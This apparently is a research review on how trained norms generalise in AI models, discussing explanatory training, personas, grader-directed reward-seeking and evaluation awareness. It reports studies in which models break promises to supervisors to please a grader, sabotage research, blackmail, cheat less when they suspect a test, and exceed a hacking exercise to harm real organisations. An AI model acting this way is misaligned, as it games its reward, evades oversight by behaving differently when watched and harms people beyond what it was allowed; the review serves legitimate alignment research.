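Anthropic's results suggest that learning the reasons for a norm helps a model generalise, because the reasons indicate what the norm requires in new cases, which examples alone can leave unclear. This can't be the full explanation, since models trained on insecure code apparently learned a much wider lesson although nobody gave them a justification for it. People can also pass on a technique that works without understanding why, as the students in Lille did with their wheels. The explanatory training might therefore have succeeded because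 of something else it contained, such as more text, more variety or a clearer picture of the character the model was supposed to have.

In Anthropic's experiments, 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, so the total amount of text doesn't explain the results well. But the amount of detail may matter. Li and colleagues compared three sets of documents based on the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the reasons for them, and the third instead added many specific sub-rules to match the second's length. Adding either reasons or sub-rules improved the agents' behaviour.

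Reasons did work better at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time after training on the bare rules, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3-32B the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. This makes sense, because a rule is harder to twist into its opposite if you know what it is for. This comparison is also the closest of these to a fair test, because Li and colleagues matched the amount of training text across the three versions.

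Other comparisons control less closely for the amount of training text. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares documents with question-and-answer pairs as ways to teach a model concern for animals. One model was trained on documents containing 5.12 million relevant tokens, and the other on question-and-answer pairs containing about 0.19 million. A difference between the two models could come from this 27-fold difference in quantity as easily as from the format.

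More varied training data helps. Kutasov and colleagues took training conversations about harmful requests and added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools that the model never needed to use. The model then improved faster on the staged temptations, although the effect was small. Too little variety can make a model overuse a behaviour. Google's team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was vague, but they included so many examples of this that it asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?".

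The advice that worked so well for Anthropic was probably more varied than the test-like scenarios, since Anthropic generated it from different parts of the constitution, and this variety may partly explain its success. But OpenAI's health conversations all came from one field and still affected behaviour in others, much as examples from a single type of problem did in Fong and colleagues' training.

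The third alternative is that the training strengthens a character, or *persona*. On this view, a model learns from human writing to imitate many characters, and later training makes one of them dominant. A character who knowingly writes insecure code may also lie, which would explain why bad behaviour spreads so far. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite research that identified patterns of internal activity linked to toxic characters, and found that strengthening these patterns made models misbehave across many tasks.

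Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 was considerably more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They suspect that it treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in science fiction would. In another experiment, they trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories, unrelated to blackmail, about admirable AIs. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But the stories also described the characters' reasons for acting as they did, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of good characters from the effect of good reasons.

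Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tried to predict which values would spread to which others. They separately trained four open models on each of 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, using two methods of training. They then measured how each resulting model treated 66 values in situations where two values conflicted. The score for the effect of training on one value, such as honesty, on another, such as fairness, was

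(after − before) / (1 − before) if the model acted more fairly, or

(after − before) / before if it acted less fairly.

Suppose a model acted fairly in 40% of conflicts before training on honesty and in 70% afterwards. Training closed half of the 60-point gap to 100%, so the score is 0.5. If the rate had instead fallen to 20%, the score would be −0.5, because the model would have lost half of its original 40 points.

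Similarity between the descriptions of two values hardly predicted how much one affected the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the models' internal activity when they acted on the two values was a better predictor, with a correlation of about 0.45. The highest correlation any measure of similarity could have achieved was about 0.89. So models seem to connect values in ways that aren't apparent from their written definitions and that researchers can only partly predict.

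Liu and colleagues also trained models on 64 different sets of six values. They inserted a reply that went against the values into the conversation, as if the model had written it, and checked whether the model returned to its values afterwards. Models did this better when the six values produced similar internal activity, with a correlation of 0.43. This fits the idea of a coherent character. But the training used examples and preferences, not explanations, so it doesn't show what effect adding reasons would have had.

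The cheese experiment is the best evidence that the content of an explanation itself matters. Both copies of the model trained on the same kinds of documents and identical chats, but they drew different lessons because the explanations differed. However, the experiment tested the direction in which a preference spreads, and a model can extend a norm in the right direction and still drop it under pressure. To test robustness, researchers could give two copies equally long and varied documents about the same admirable character, with sound reasons for the character's conduct in one set and irrelevant reasons in the other. If sound reasons make norms robust, the copy that received them should resist temptation better.

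Teaching a model good values can also have unwelcome effects. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which training models to be warmer and more empathetic made them more likely to flatter users and considerably more likely to make errors. Developers who add a norm therefore need to check how it affects the model's other norms.

### Models that side with their grader

Reinforcement learning can fail to teach a model the intended norm and instead teach it to do whatever earns a reward from its *grader*, the automated process that scores its responses. As long as the grader rewards honesty, a model that has learned to be honest will behave the same way as one that has learned only to get high scores.

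To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty while the grader rewarded finishing the task, and the other's implied the reverse. They then gave each copy a programming task in which it had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and completing the work.

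The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap between the two conditions grew from 16 points to 78. The late version was clearly able to keep a promise, since it usually did so when it thought that would score well. In some cases it acknowledged the conflict in its reasoning before breaking the promise.

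Højmark and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning had just made the model more easily swayed by documents. They used preferences about programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. There was much less change when the documents contrasted the preferences of two other parties, such as users and developers, so the growing influence was mostly the grader's.

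These versions of o3 behave a little like people who follow a norm only for approval, which is roughly how children start to comply in Heyes's account. But children usually learn other motives later, while a model's reinforcement learning may keep strengthening the approval motive. Released models also have safety training, so the 87% does not estimate how often released models break promises.

The finding makes it harder to interpret OpenAI's study of beneficial traits, which also used reinforcement learning. A model that had become truthful and fair would do well on most of the 53 tests, but so might one that had become better at guessing which answers get high grades on such tests. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their own methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

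### Models that suspect a test

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ran most of these experiments on their own models. This is often unavoidable, because outsiders usually can't retrain a company's best model, but it means that a company with an interest in good results also chose the training material and the tests. Li and colleagues used open models, which makes their work easier to check, and Google's partial success with a similar method is useful because it comes from a competitor. Outsiders have also tested some finished models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models, including a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, and found no confirmed case of research sabotage. Such tests can support a company's claims about how a model behaves, but not its claims about which part of the training produced that behaviour.

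A more serious difficulty is that models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one test. A model could consider this without acting on it, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a review of the same model's internal activity that linked awareness of a test to a specific choice it made in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts. For three earlier models, the figures were between 32% and 36%. As cheema points out, these figures don't show whether the models behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

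peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect in one setting. The test was a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut, with or without a line at the start saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheating only fell from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one very obvious trap, and peralice calls it tentative. But a 27-point change from a single sentence is larger than the whole improvement from 22% to 3% in Anthropic's experiment.

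Test awareness could therefore be mistaken for the effect of teaching a value. If training on ethical advice made a model better at recognising staged temptations, the model would resist more of them in tests without behaving any better elsewhere. The models in Anthropic's experiments couldn't have recognised the blackmail scenario from their pretraining, which ended before the company published it, but they could still have recognised it as contrived. To address this problem, OpenAI included 16 tests based on real users' conversations. The model trained on good traits did better on 14 of them, but the average gain was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 across all 53 tests. The artificial style of the other tests may explain some of the larger gain, though they also measured different things.

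Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave better. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with a connection to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model's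 reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.
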